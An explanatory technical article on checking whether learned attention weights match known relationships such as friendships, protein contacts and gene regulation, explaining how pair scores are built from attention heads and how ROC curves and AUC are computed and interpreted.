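# Testing whether learned attention matches known relationships, with ROC curves and AUC

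## What is compared: learned weights and known relationships

Many neural networks compute a number for each pair of things they process, and researchers often interpret these numbers, called attention weights, as showing real relationships. Knyazev, Augusta and Taylor (2021), in *Learning temporal attention in dynamic graphs with bilinear interactions*, trained a network on a log of who messaged, phoned or came near whom among 83 people in a student dormitory study. They compared its attention weights with the participants' own reports of who their close friends were. They measured the match by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen pair of friends gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair of non-friends, with ties counting as half. The highest AUC was 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. The log also included a few hundred close-friend records, so the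 training data contained some information about friendship.

What a figure like 84% is worth depends on the two tables behind it, one of learned numbers and one of labels.

### Graphs and attention

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, together with a list of the pairs that have a link. Each linked pair is an edge, and a pair without a link is a non-edge. In a friendship graph the nodes are people. In a graph of a protein they can be the amino acids along its chain (also called residues), with an edge wherever two of them lie close together in the folded molecule. An adjacency matrix holds the same information as a square table, with a 1 for each edge and a 0 for each non-edge. Take three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, of whom only Ana and Ben are friends:

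| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cleo** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is symmetric because friendship here is mutual. If Ana named Ben as a friend but Ben did not name Ana, the graph would be directed and one of their two 1s would be a 0. The reference graph is the labelled graph that a test uses as its standard.

Attention produces a table of the same shape, with fractions in place of the ones and zeros. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Each item enters as a list of numbers, its representation. The network multiplies that list by three learned matrices and so obtains three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update item $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with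 every item's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up). It divides each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, because very large scores would make training stall. Then it applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

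The output for item $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$. For all items at once, the same calculation reads

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose Ana's query is (1, 0, 2, 1), and the keys are (0, 1, 1, 0) for Ana, (1, 3, 1, 1) for Ben and (0, 2, 0, 0) for Cleo. The dot products are 2, 4 and 0. The keys have four entries, so the network divides by 2 and gets 1, 2 and 0. Exponentiating gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing by that total gives weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), Ana's output is (0.33, 0.76), most of it from Ben. Ben and Cleo have queries of their own, and the full table might look like this, with one row for each person whose representation the network is updating:

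| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| **Ben** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Cleo** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The attention matrix looks a lot like an adjacency matrix, but it behaves differently in two ways. Ana's weight on Ben is 0.67 while Ben's weight on Ana is 0.30, because the two weights come from different queries and keys. Each row also has to sum to 1, even if the person has no friends. Cleo has none, yet Cleo's weight on Ana (0.40) is larger than Ben's (0.30). This isn't an error in the network, because softmax can't produce a row of zeros.

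The resemblance has a mathematical basis. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) treats the attention matrix as an alternative adjacency matrix, and Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, works out the correspondence equation by equation. A graph neural network updates each node from the representations of its neighbours. A transformer does the same on a graph in which every item neighbours every other, with attention setting how much each neighbour contributes. However, the attention matrix can serve as an adjacency matrix inside the network without resembling any graph in the outside world.

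### Heads, layers and other kinds of learned weight

Real transformers produce many such tables for one input, one from each attention head. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads, reasoning that a single head would average different kinds of relation together. They stacked six layers in the half of the model that reads the input, which makes 48 tables for one sentence. Later models have more. ProtBert, one of the protein models examined in *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020), has 30 layers of 16 heads, or 480 tables. Getting a single number for the attention between Ana and Ben therefore requires choosing a head or a way of combining heads.

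Stacking layers also changes what a weight refers to. After the attention step, a layer adds the result to the old representation and passes each item separately through a small feed-forward network, which, as Joshi points out, has considerably more learned parameters than the attention does. By the second layer, the representation in Ben's position already contains some information from Ana and Cleo, so a large weight on that position applies to a mixture of all three. A weight's effect also depends on the value it multiplies, so a weight of 0.67 on a value close to zero adds almost nothing to the result.

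*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced graph attention, which covers only the pairs that a supplied graph already links, whereas transformer attention covers every pair. The model computes a score for item $j$ only if $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ or $i$ itself. It uses a small learned network instead of the dot product and applies the softmax over that neighbourhood alone, so items outside it get no weight. Such weights can rank the edges of the supplied graph by importance, but they cannot discover that graph, and testing them against it would be circular. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports no AUC for the runs in which attention was confined to the true edges, because the match was perfect by construction.

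Other models infer the edges in a separate component. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) does this for moving objects. An encoder takes in the objects' trajectories and outputs, for each pair, a probability for each of a few edge types. A decoder then predicts the next positions from the current ones and the inferred edges, using a different small network for each type. The softmax runs over the edge types of one pair, whereas in attention it runs over the possible partners of one item. An object can therefore have no edges, if one of the types stands for "no interaction". The types are unlabelled, so the researcher has to work out afterwards which of them corresponds to, say, a spring. Knyazev and colleagues borrowed this encoder. Their "temporal attention" is an edge variable that the encoder infers and the model then uses to weight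 the information passing between people.

### Where the labels come from

People call the reference graph "ground truth" in all of these tests, and the phrase covers at least three different things.

In some studies, the experimenters planted the relationships. Dubbeldam and colleagues drew random graphs over ten variables, generated tables of data from them, and trained networks to predict one column from the rest. An edge in their graphs means that two columns remain dependent once all the other columns are known. In a chain $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$, the outer two columns may well be correlated, but $x_0$ adds nothing about $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known, so that pair is a non-edge. Kipf and colleagues simulated particles and joined each pair by a spring with probability one half. In their simulation of electric charges, every pair interacts, and the label records whether the two attract or repel.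 Planted labels are as close to real ground truth as this field gets, because the experimenters generated the data from them. Even so, the labels partly depend on convention. For part of their data, Dubbeldam and colleagues started from a graph of causes and effects, and had to link any two causes that share an effect to make the graph undirected.

For proteins, the labels come from physical measurements. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, counts two residues as a contact if they lie within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in an experimentally determined structure, and considers only pairs at least 24 positions apart along the chain. Vig and colleagues use the same distance but include pairs as few as 6 positions apart. Thorstenson measures between beta carbons on one benchmark and between alpha carbons on another, and notes that earlier work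 set the limit at 10 angstroms. Because the ground truth depends on the cutoff as well as the measured distance, a pair 8.1 angstroms apart is not a contact under the 8-angstrom limit but can be one under the 10-angstrom limit.

Curated and self-reported labels are the least exact. For genes, researchers use databases such as TRRUST and DoRothEA, which list which genes regulate others. Kendiukhov (2026) notes in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* that these databases contain only a fraction of the true interactions. A missing link often means that nobody has recorded it, so a high score for a real but unrecorded link counts against the model.

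Friendship labels are self-reported. The dormitory data come from the Social Evolution study, which Dong, Lepri and Pentland describe in *Modeling the Co-evolution of Behaviors and Social Relationships Using Mobile Phone Data*. Residents filled in monthly surveys about their close friends, whom they socialized with and whom they discussed politics with, while their phones logged calls, messages and nearby devices. The surveys therefore yield several reference graphs for the same group of people. Even within one graph, two people may answer differently about each other. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?*, Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) found that only 35% of the friendships reported in this dataset (555 of 1,596) were reciprocal. The analyst has to decide whether a one-sided nomination counts as an edge, and that decision affects most of the reported friendships. In a separate comparison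 of phone records with survey answers, *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (Eagle, Pentland and Lazer, 2009) called the two "overlapping but distinct". People's reports of their physical proximity to others differed from the phone record depending on how recent and how memorable the encounters were. A network trained on phone events could therefore describe behaviour correctly and still disagree with the survey.

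### Prediction, agreement and use

A model may predict well, its weights may agree with the labels, and it may use those weights to make its predictions. These three claims are easy to confuse, even once the weights and labels are settled, but each can be true without the others.

Training usually rewards only prediction. The networks that Dubbeldam and colleagues tested were trained only to predict the target column, and they mostly did so better than XGBoost, a strong conventional method built from decision trees. Yet the AUC of their weights against the planted graph was about 0.5, no better than chance. The graph was still useful for prediction, since restricting the networks to its edges improved predictions for all but one of the models, mainly when training data were scarce. Ordinary training did not lead the networks to that graph, or at least not in a form that could be detected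 after the researchers averaged the weights over heads and layers.

Kipf and colleagues found a milder version of this with their charged particles. The model labelled about 82% of pairs correctly, and its prediction error one step ahead was almost the same as that of a model given the true graph (0.00105 against 0.00104). They attribute this to distant particles barely affecting each other, so that mislabelling those pairs adds little error. The mistakes matter more in longer predictions, and at twenty steps the error was 24% larger than with the true graph.

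The obvious reference graph is sometimes the wrong one for the task. Kipf and colleagues applied their method to recordings of a person walking, where the obvious reference is the skeleton, with an edge wherever a bone joins two joints. The skeleton was a rather poor basis for predicting the motion. The model instead learned an edge type that mostly linked a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. That graph would look like a failure if it were scored against the skeleton.

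Attention weights can match known relationships without the model using them, and this case matters most to anyone who wants to explain a model. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, by how well each one's weights recovered the links in TRRUST. Kendiukhov then used ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a network to see whether its behaviour changes, and measured how well the model's scores picked out the genes that respond when an experimenter turns another gene down. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST left the AUC at 0.701, statistically indistinguishable from the original 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a tiny but significant drop. However, disabling the TRRUST-matching heads shifted the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads, so anyone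 testing whether a model uses certain heads has to specify which output they mean.

Designing a model to make its predictions through its inferred edges does not guarantee that it will use them. Over a single time step, an object moves in nearly a straight line at constant speed, so a decoder can ignore the edges completely and lose very little accuracy. Kipf and colleagues, who built a model of this kind, therefore trained its decoder to predict ten steps at a time, because ignoring the edges over that span makes the predictions much less accurate.

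Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human-provided labels, because such labels reflect what people expect of the model, and an explanation should work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Much the same objection applies to a protein contact map, which is measured but still describes the protein rather than the model. Vig and colleagues called their comparison of attention with contacts "purely associative" and did not offer it as an explanation of the models' predictions.

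## How attention is turned into one score for each pair

Computing an AUC requires one number for each pair, called the pair score. ProtBert's 480 heads give 960 numbers for any two residues, 480 in each direction, and these have to be combined into one. Some choices about how to combine them can reverse which of two pairs ranks higher.

Dubbeldam and colleagues describe nearly every step of their method, so it is a good one to follow. They ran each trained network on its test data and averaged the attention weights from every head and layer into one table for the ten variables. Then they set the diagonal to zero, divided each row by its largest entry, and compared the off-diagonal entries with the planted graph.

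### Averaging over inputs, heads and layers

Averaging attention over inputs requires every input to contain the same items. The columns of a data table meet this requirement, as do genes, which an analyst can match by name across cells. Protein residues do not, because the third residue of one protein doesn't correspond to the third residue of another, so each protein needs a separate table of scores.

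The average also weakens any relationship that holds in only some of the inputs. Kendiukhov's formula for gene models puts the pooled strength of a link at about $(n_1/N)\rho_1$, where $n_1$ of $N$ cells have the link active and $\rho_1$ is its strength in those cells. A link with a strength of 0.6 in a tenth of the cells comes out at about 0.06. In all nine runs of scGPT, another gene model, on kidney cells, the top-scoring pairs matched TRRUST less well with 1,000 cells than with 200. The decline was confined to the top of the ranking, since the AUC over all pairs rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells grew.

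Kendiukhov's remedy is to group similar cells, score each gene pair within each group and keep the pair's highest score. On brain data, this improved recovery of TRRUST links by a factor of up to 1.85. However, the methods section describes the within-group scores as correlations between genes' activity, so the improvement is weak evidence about attention.

Averaging over heads or layers raises a similar problem. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of an item's attention on its true partner and another puts 0.9 on the next item in the sequence. Averaging the heads gives both pairs about the same score, so the score no longer distinguishes the true partner from the next item. Different layers can also match different reference graphs, and averaging over layers blends these matches. Kendiukhov found that attention in Geneformer's first layer matched a database of interacting proteins (AUC 0.640) better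 than it matched the regulatory links in TRRUST (0.558). In the sixteenth of the 18 layers, attention matched the regulatory links better (0.750) than the interacting proteins (0.525).

Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that averaging might hide some signals, but they found no strong evidence that combining the maps another way would change their conclusions. Using only the best head avoids this problem, but it inflates the AUC if the analyst picks that head using the same labels used to compute the AUC.

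### Self-attention and the softmax row

The reference graph has no edges from an item to itself, so there is no label to compare self-attention with, and the diagonal is removed. This also discards information about how much each item attended to other items overall, rather than to itself.

The bigger difficulty is that every row sums to 1, so the size of a weight depends on how many items share the row. Take three nodes:

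| Node | Weight on each partner | Weight on each other item | Scores after dividing by the row's largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.30 (2 partners) | 0.05 (8 others) | 1 and 0.17 |
| **C** | 0.02 (40 partners) | 0.005 (40 others) | 1 and 0.25 |
| **D** | no partners | 0.10 (10 others) | 1 |

In the rows for A and C, every partner scores higher than every non-partner, so each row alone has an AUC of 1. Pooling the two rows gives 42 true edges and 48 non-edges, or 42 × 48 = 2,016 comparisons. In 320 of these, one of C's 40 partners, at 0.02, scores below one of A's 8 non-partners, at 0.05. The pooled AUC is therefore 1,696/2,016, or 0.84.

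Using the scores from before the softmax doesn't solve this. Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so nothing in training makes the scores comparable across rows.

Dividing each row by its largest entry solves the problem for A and C, and the pooled AUC returns to 1. Dubbeldam and colleagues divide for a similar reason. Softmax prevents a row from holding two values close to 1, but a variable in a real graph can have several strong links. Division causes a problem for D, however, which has no partners and spreads its attention evenly. With D included, division raises the pooled AUC from 0.70 to only 0.91, because all ten of D's non-edges now score 1 and tie with the true edges.

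Deleting the diagonal first can make this worse. Dubbeldam and colleagues reason that a variable unrelated to the others should put its attention on itself. Suppose such a variable has a weight of 0.97 on itself and weights of 0.02 and 0.01 on two others. Deleting the diagonal removes the 0.97, and rescaling then turns the other two weights into 1 and 0.5, so the isolated variable ends up with a link as strong as any in the table.

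The order of the steps matters too, and here the paper is ambiguous. Its main text averages the maps first and corrects them afterwards, while the equations in its appendix divide each head's map separately. Suppose that in Ana's row one head gives Ben 0.60 and Cleo 0.20, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.04, with the rest on Ana:

- Averaging first gives 0.305 and 0.12, which division turns into 1 and 0.39, so Ben ranks higher.
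- Dividing first gives Ben 1 and 0.25, and Cleo 0.33 and 1. The averages are 0.63 and 0.67, so Cleo ranks higher.

The second head put 95% of its weight on Ana's own position, but dividing first gives its slight preference for Cleo as much influence as the first head's strong preference for Ben.

One of the networks they tested, FiGNN, has no node for the column it predicts, so they filled that column's entries with zeros. This puts the column's true edges at the bottom of the ranking, whatever the network learned. If the other scores were random, the AUC would be $0.5 + (n - e)/2$, where $e$ is the share of true edges that involve the predicted column and $n$ is the share of non-edges that do. The AUC would then be below 0.5 whenever $e$ is greater than $n$.

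Another remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and compute a separate AUC for each row. Kendiukhov did this for each gene when testing predictions of what happens after an experimenter turns that gene down. With this method, A and C each get an AUC of 1, and D gets none because its row has no true edges. Rows with very few true edges give erratic values. In a separate test against TRRUST, 13 of the 18 regulators that Kendiukhov could score had only one or two known targets among about 2,000 genes, and the AUCs of those 13 ranged from 0.35 to 0.997.

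### Direction and background

Protein contact is always mutual, and friendship can be. A mutual relationship has one label per pair, but attention gives each pair two weights, one in each direction, so the analyst has to combine them, either by averaging them or by taking the larger. In the three-person table from the previous section, Ana and Cleo have weights of 0.09 and 0.40, and Ben and Cleo have 0.20 and 0.35. Averaging ranks Ben and Cleo higher (0.275 against 0.245), but taking the larger weight ranks Ana and Cleo higher (0.40 against 0.35).

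Either way, the direction is lost. This doesn't matter for contacts, but it does for gene regulation, where the label records which gene controls which. Dubbeldam and colleagues don't describe combining the two directions. Their labels are symmetric but their scores may not be, so each pair enters the AUC twice, once in each direction.

Some items get high scores with nearly everything. Average-product correction subtracts the score one would expect from the two items' general levels:

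$$F^{\text{APC}}_{ij} = F_{ij} - \frac{\bar F_{i\cdot}\,\bar F_{\cdot j}}{\bar F_{\cdot\cdot}}$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the pair score, $\bar F_{i\cdot}$ is the mean of row $i$, $\bar F_{\cdot j}$ is the mean of column $j$, and $\bar F_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the mean of the whole table. Biologists devised the correction for statistics computed from aligned protein sequences, before protein language models existed.

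Suppose the overall mean is 0.02. Two residues with means of 0.06 and 0.05 have a pair score of 0.16. Their expected score is 0.06 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 0.15, and subtracting it leaves a corrected score of 0.01. Two other residues, each with a mean of 0.02, have a pair score of only 0.08, but their expected score is 0.02, so their corrected score is 0.06 and they rank above the first pair.

The correction's effect depends on whether the analyst symmetrises the attention matrix first. In a raw matrix with $n$ items, every row mean and the overall mean equal $1/n$. These cancel, so the correction only subtracts the column mean. This adjusts for how much attention the receiving item gets overall, but makes no adjustment for the item that gives it. Symmetrising first makes the row means differ, and the correction then adjusts for both items in the same way.

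A high mean can come from true edges, as with a person who has many friends or a gene that regulates hundreds of others, and the correction then lowers the scores of those edges. This should be less of a problem for protein contacts, because only a limited number of residues can fit around any one residue.

### Weighting by the value vectors

Raw weights also don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

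In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore scored each pair by the length of the whole contribution, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They applied this to BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT puts large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a contentless marker between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these items contribute little, because their vectors are short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words.

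This matters for the row problem because a head can approximate a row of zeros by putting most of its weight on an item with a very short vector. Raw weights would show one strong link in such a row, but the length-based scores would all be close to zero, which is correct for a node like D.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared both scores with labels. They trained a German-to-English translation model, matched each English word to the German word with the highest score, and checked the matches against a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. The choice of which English word to assign each row of attention to made a bigger difference. A translation model reads one English word while producing the next, so each row could belong to either. With weights, assigning rows to the word being produced gave an error rate of 47.7%, compared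 with 29.8% for the word being read.

Length is still an incomplete measure, because two long contributions pointing in opposite directions cancel out. It also matters whether contributions are measured before or after they are added together. Kendiukhov tried a value-weighted score on Geneformer that first added up everything each gene received, then measured how similar two genes' totals were. Its best AUC against TRRUST was 0.606, compared with 0.718 for raw attention. The totals don't preserve the separate contributions, and two genes can have similar totals without attending to each other. The result counts against that score, but it doesn't test the method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which measures each contribution before the addition.

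### Fitting the combination to the labels

Instead of averaging the heads, an analyst can let the labels decide how much each one counts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, did this for ESM-2, a family of protein models. For each pair of residues they took the attention weight from every layer and head, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the pair is in contact:

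$$P(\text{contact}_{ij}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{l,h} \beta_{lh}\, a^{(l,h)}_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ comes from head $h$ of layer $l$. The coefficients $\beta$ come from the fit, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers call such a fitted readout a linear probe.

A plain average over heads uses no labels. Picking the best of ProtBert's 480 heads uses labels to make one choice, and a regression over all of them uses labels to set 481 numbers. Once labels set the coefficients, the score is a trained predictor rather than a direct measure of attention. Some coefficients can be negative, so that low attention between a pair counts as evidence of contact, and many weak cues can add up to a good prediction even when no single head resembles a contact map. A high AUC is then evidence that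 the attention weights contain information about contacts, but not that they are a contact map.

The analyst has to score a trained predictor on proteins that were not used to fit it. The analyst also ought to fit the same regression to an untrained copy of the network, to see how well the regression performs by itself.

For some purposes, such as comparing two models, none of this is a drawback. Maiwald and colleagues compared probes on models trained with and without viral proteins to find out what a model loses when its training data exclude them. At the largest model size, contact predictions for viral proteins were 2.8 percentage points less precise for the model trained without them. Both models had the same kind of probe, so the probe's own ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

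### Combining layers along paths

Averaging over layers ignores the mixing that stacked layers cause: what Ana's position takes from Ben's may be information that Ben's position took from Cleo's one layer earlier. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace such paths. They average the heads in each layer and mix the result half and half with the identity matrix, because a transformer adds each layer's attention output to the old representation:

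$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

They then multiply the matrices, $R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$. Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the weights of all paths between two positions, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. If two layers both had the three-person table from the previous section, Ana's row in $R$ would be 0.44 for Ana, 0.47 for Ben and 0.09 for Cleo. More than a third of Cleo's 0.09 comes from the path through Ben.

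To test this, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69, so rollout mostly restored a match that had weakened in later layers. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, rollout's correlation with another measure of importance was only 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions and that it favours the earliest words in models that attend only to preceding words.

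Rollout is still used, for example in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies the same half-and-half rule to an image model. But it becomes less suitable for pair scores as depth grows, because multiplying layers tends to make the rows of $R$ more alike. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) describes this effect using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. The coefficient is 1 when two rows have no overlap and 0 when all rows are identical. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, so it tends to shrink as more layers are multiplied.

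In the three-person example, one layer has a coefficient of 0.58 and two layers together have 0.33. Twelve such layers would have at most 0.0015, and the rows for Ana, Ben and Cleo would be practically the same. The score for a pair would then depend only on which item is the source, and an AUC computed from it would test whether popular items have more edges. This needn't happen in every network, because a layer with a coefficient of 1 contributes no contraction. In the models Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age from metabolic measurements, the rows of the rollout matrix did become more similar with depth. They also point out that rollout leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks.

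Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, adapted the idea of paths to graph attention, where a supplied graph limits who can attend to whom. Their method, GAtt, scores an edge by its contribution to the network's output for one target node. It starts from the computation tree, which has the target at its root. Below the root are the target's neighbours and the target itself, below each of those are its own neighbours and itself, and so on, with one level for each layer. The same edge can appear several times. GAtt multiplies the edge's weight at each appearance by all the weights between there and the root, and adds up the results. In matrix form, the score of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ for target $v$ is

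$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{vj}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{ji}$$

where $[A(m)]_{ji}$ is the weight that $j$ puts on $i$ in layer $m$, and the product in front is the identity matrix when $m = L$.

Shin and colleagues score an edge from node 40 to node 27, where node 27 is the target of a two-layer network. In the last layer, the edge has a weight of 0.25 and leads directly to the target. In the first layer, it has a weight of 0.9, which is multiplied by node 27's last-layer weight on itself, 0.25, because the information must also pass through that layer. The score is the sum of the two contributions, 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

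A plain average over the two layers would give 0.575 to this edge and to any other with the same two weights. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 had those weights. Its last-layer weight changes node 40 too late to affect node 27, so GAtt counts only its first-layer weight, 0.9. If node 27's last-layer weight on node 40 is 0.25, as above, GAtt gives the edge 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. On two synthetic benchmarks, GAtt matched the planted explanations better than layer averaging did.

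GAtt gives each edge a separate score for every target node, which suits those benchmarks because their labels mark the edges that matter for a given node. A friendship graph or a contact map has one label per pair, so the analyst would have to combine the scores over targets. Summing the scores tends to favour edges in well-connected parts of the graph, since those edges appear in more trees.

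## How the ROC test works and why accuracy misleads when true edges are rare

Once every pair has a score and a label, the rest of the test is counting. Suppose a reference graph covers ten pairs. The three edges score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the seven non-edges score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Compare every edge with every non-edge, which makes 3 × 7 = 21 comparisons, and count 1 when the edge scores higher and a half when the two tie:

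- The edge at 0.9 beats all seven non-edges, for 7 points.
- The edge at 0.6 beats everything except the non-edge at 0.7, for 6 points.
- The edge at 0.3 beats four non-edges and ties with one, for 4.5 points.

That makes 17.5 points out of 21, so the AUC is 0.83.

In a large graph, there are too many pairs of true edges and non-edges to compare them all, but a random sample is enough to estimate AUC. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the estimate as $(n_1 + 0.5\,n_2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of random comparisons, $n_1$ is the number in which the true edge scores higher, and $n_2$ is the number of ties. With 10,000 independent comparisons and a true AUC of 0.86, the standard error is about 0.0035.

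### From counting wins to the ROC curve

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection theory. To draw the curve, choose a threshold and flag every pair that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of edges flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-edges flagged. Then lower the threshold step by step:

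| Threshold | Edges flagged | Non-edges flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/7 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5/7 | 3/8 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3/10 |

The last column, precision, is the share of flagged pairs that are edges. The ROC curve doesn't use it, but it becomes important below.

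The curve has FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left corner, where nothing is flagged, and goes straight up to 1/3 when the threshold reaches 0.9. It then moves right by 1/7, up to 2/3, and right by another 1/7. At 0.3 an edge and a non-edge are flagged together, so the curve climbs diagonally to the top, then runs flat to the top right corner. A score with no information about the labels would, on average, follow the diagonal from bottom left to top right, with an area of 0.5 beneath it.

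Each non-edge adds a strip 1/7 wide to the area under the curve. The strip's height is the share of edges that score higher than that non-edge, with ties counting as half. One of the three edges scores higher than the non-edge at 0.7, so that strip's area is 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/21. The strip for 0.4 has an area of 2/21, the one for 0.3 has 2.5/21, and the last four have 3/21 each. The total area is 17.5/21, which equals the share of comparisons won.

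The same number also comes out of a much older statistical test. Rank all ten scores from the bottom and give tied scores the average of their ranks. The edges then have ranks 10, 8 and 5.5, which sum to 23.5. An item's rank is 1 plus the number of items it beats, with ties counting as half. The edges' rank sum therefore contains their wins over non-edges, their wins over one another, and 1 for each edge. With $n_1$ edges, the wins among themselves always total $n_1(n_1-1)/2$, whichever edge is on top. Subtracting the parts that don't involve non-edges leaves

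$$U = R - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

where $R$ is the edges' rank sum and $n_0$ is the number of non-edges. Here $U = 23.5 - 6 = 17.5$. This $U$ is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. Many call the test by Wilcoxon's name instead, as does *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) in describing the equivalence. In practice it means that a computer can find an exact AUC by sorting the scores once.

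### Only the order of the scores matters

The AUC depends only on the ranks of the scores, so squaring all ten scores or dividing them by a thousand leaves it at 0.83. Dividing each row of an attention table by its own largest entry can change the AUC, because it can reorder pairs from different rows. That is why it could raise the pooled AUC from 0.84 to 1 in the earlier example of nodes A and C.

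An analyst can therefore compare attention weights with correlations or any other pair score without putting them on a common scale. But AUC does not measure how much the scores differ. If every edge had a weight of 0.0011 and every non-edge 0.0010, the AUC would be 1, even though the network would weight the two groups almost equally.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to draw the ROC curve through a group of tied scores: edges first, non-edges first, or a straight line between the two. In the ten-pair example, these give AUCs of 18/21, 17/21 and 17.5/21. The differences are small because there is only one tie. If all the pairs tied, the AUCs would be 1, 0 and 0.5, and only the last makes sense. According to the paper, plotting tools normally use either the straight line or the non-edges-first rule. A sparse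 attention table may have thousands of weights that are exactly zero, so anyone testing one should check which method the software uses.

### Why accuracy fails on a sparse graph

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that a method labels correctly, is close to useless here because so few pairs are true edges. Besides the dormitory data, Knyazev and colleagues ran their model on data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can follow one another. Their extract has 284 users and, by the end, 710 follow links. Following is one-directional, so the calculations here use ordered pairs of users, and there are 284 × 283 = 80,372 of these. The edge density is 710/80,372, or 0.88%.

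Answering "no link" for every pair is right for 79,662 of the 80,372 pairs, an accuracy of 99.1%, but finds no links. Its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison between a linked and an unlinked pair is a tie. Knyazev and colleagues chose AUC for this reason, writing that accuracy "would give overoptimistic estimates". Their learned weights reached an AUC of 0.86 against the follow links.

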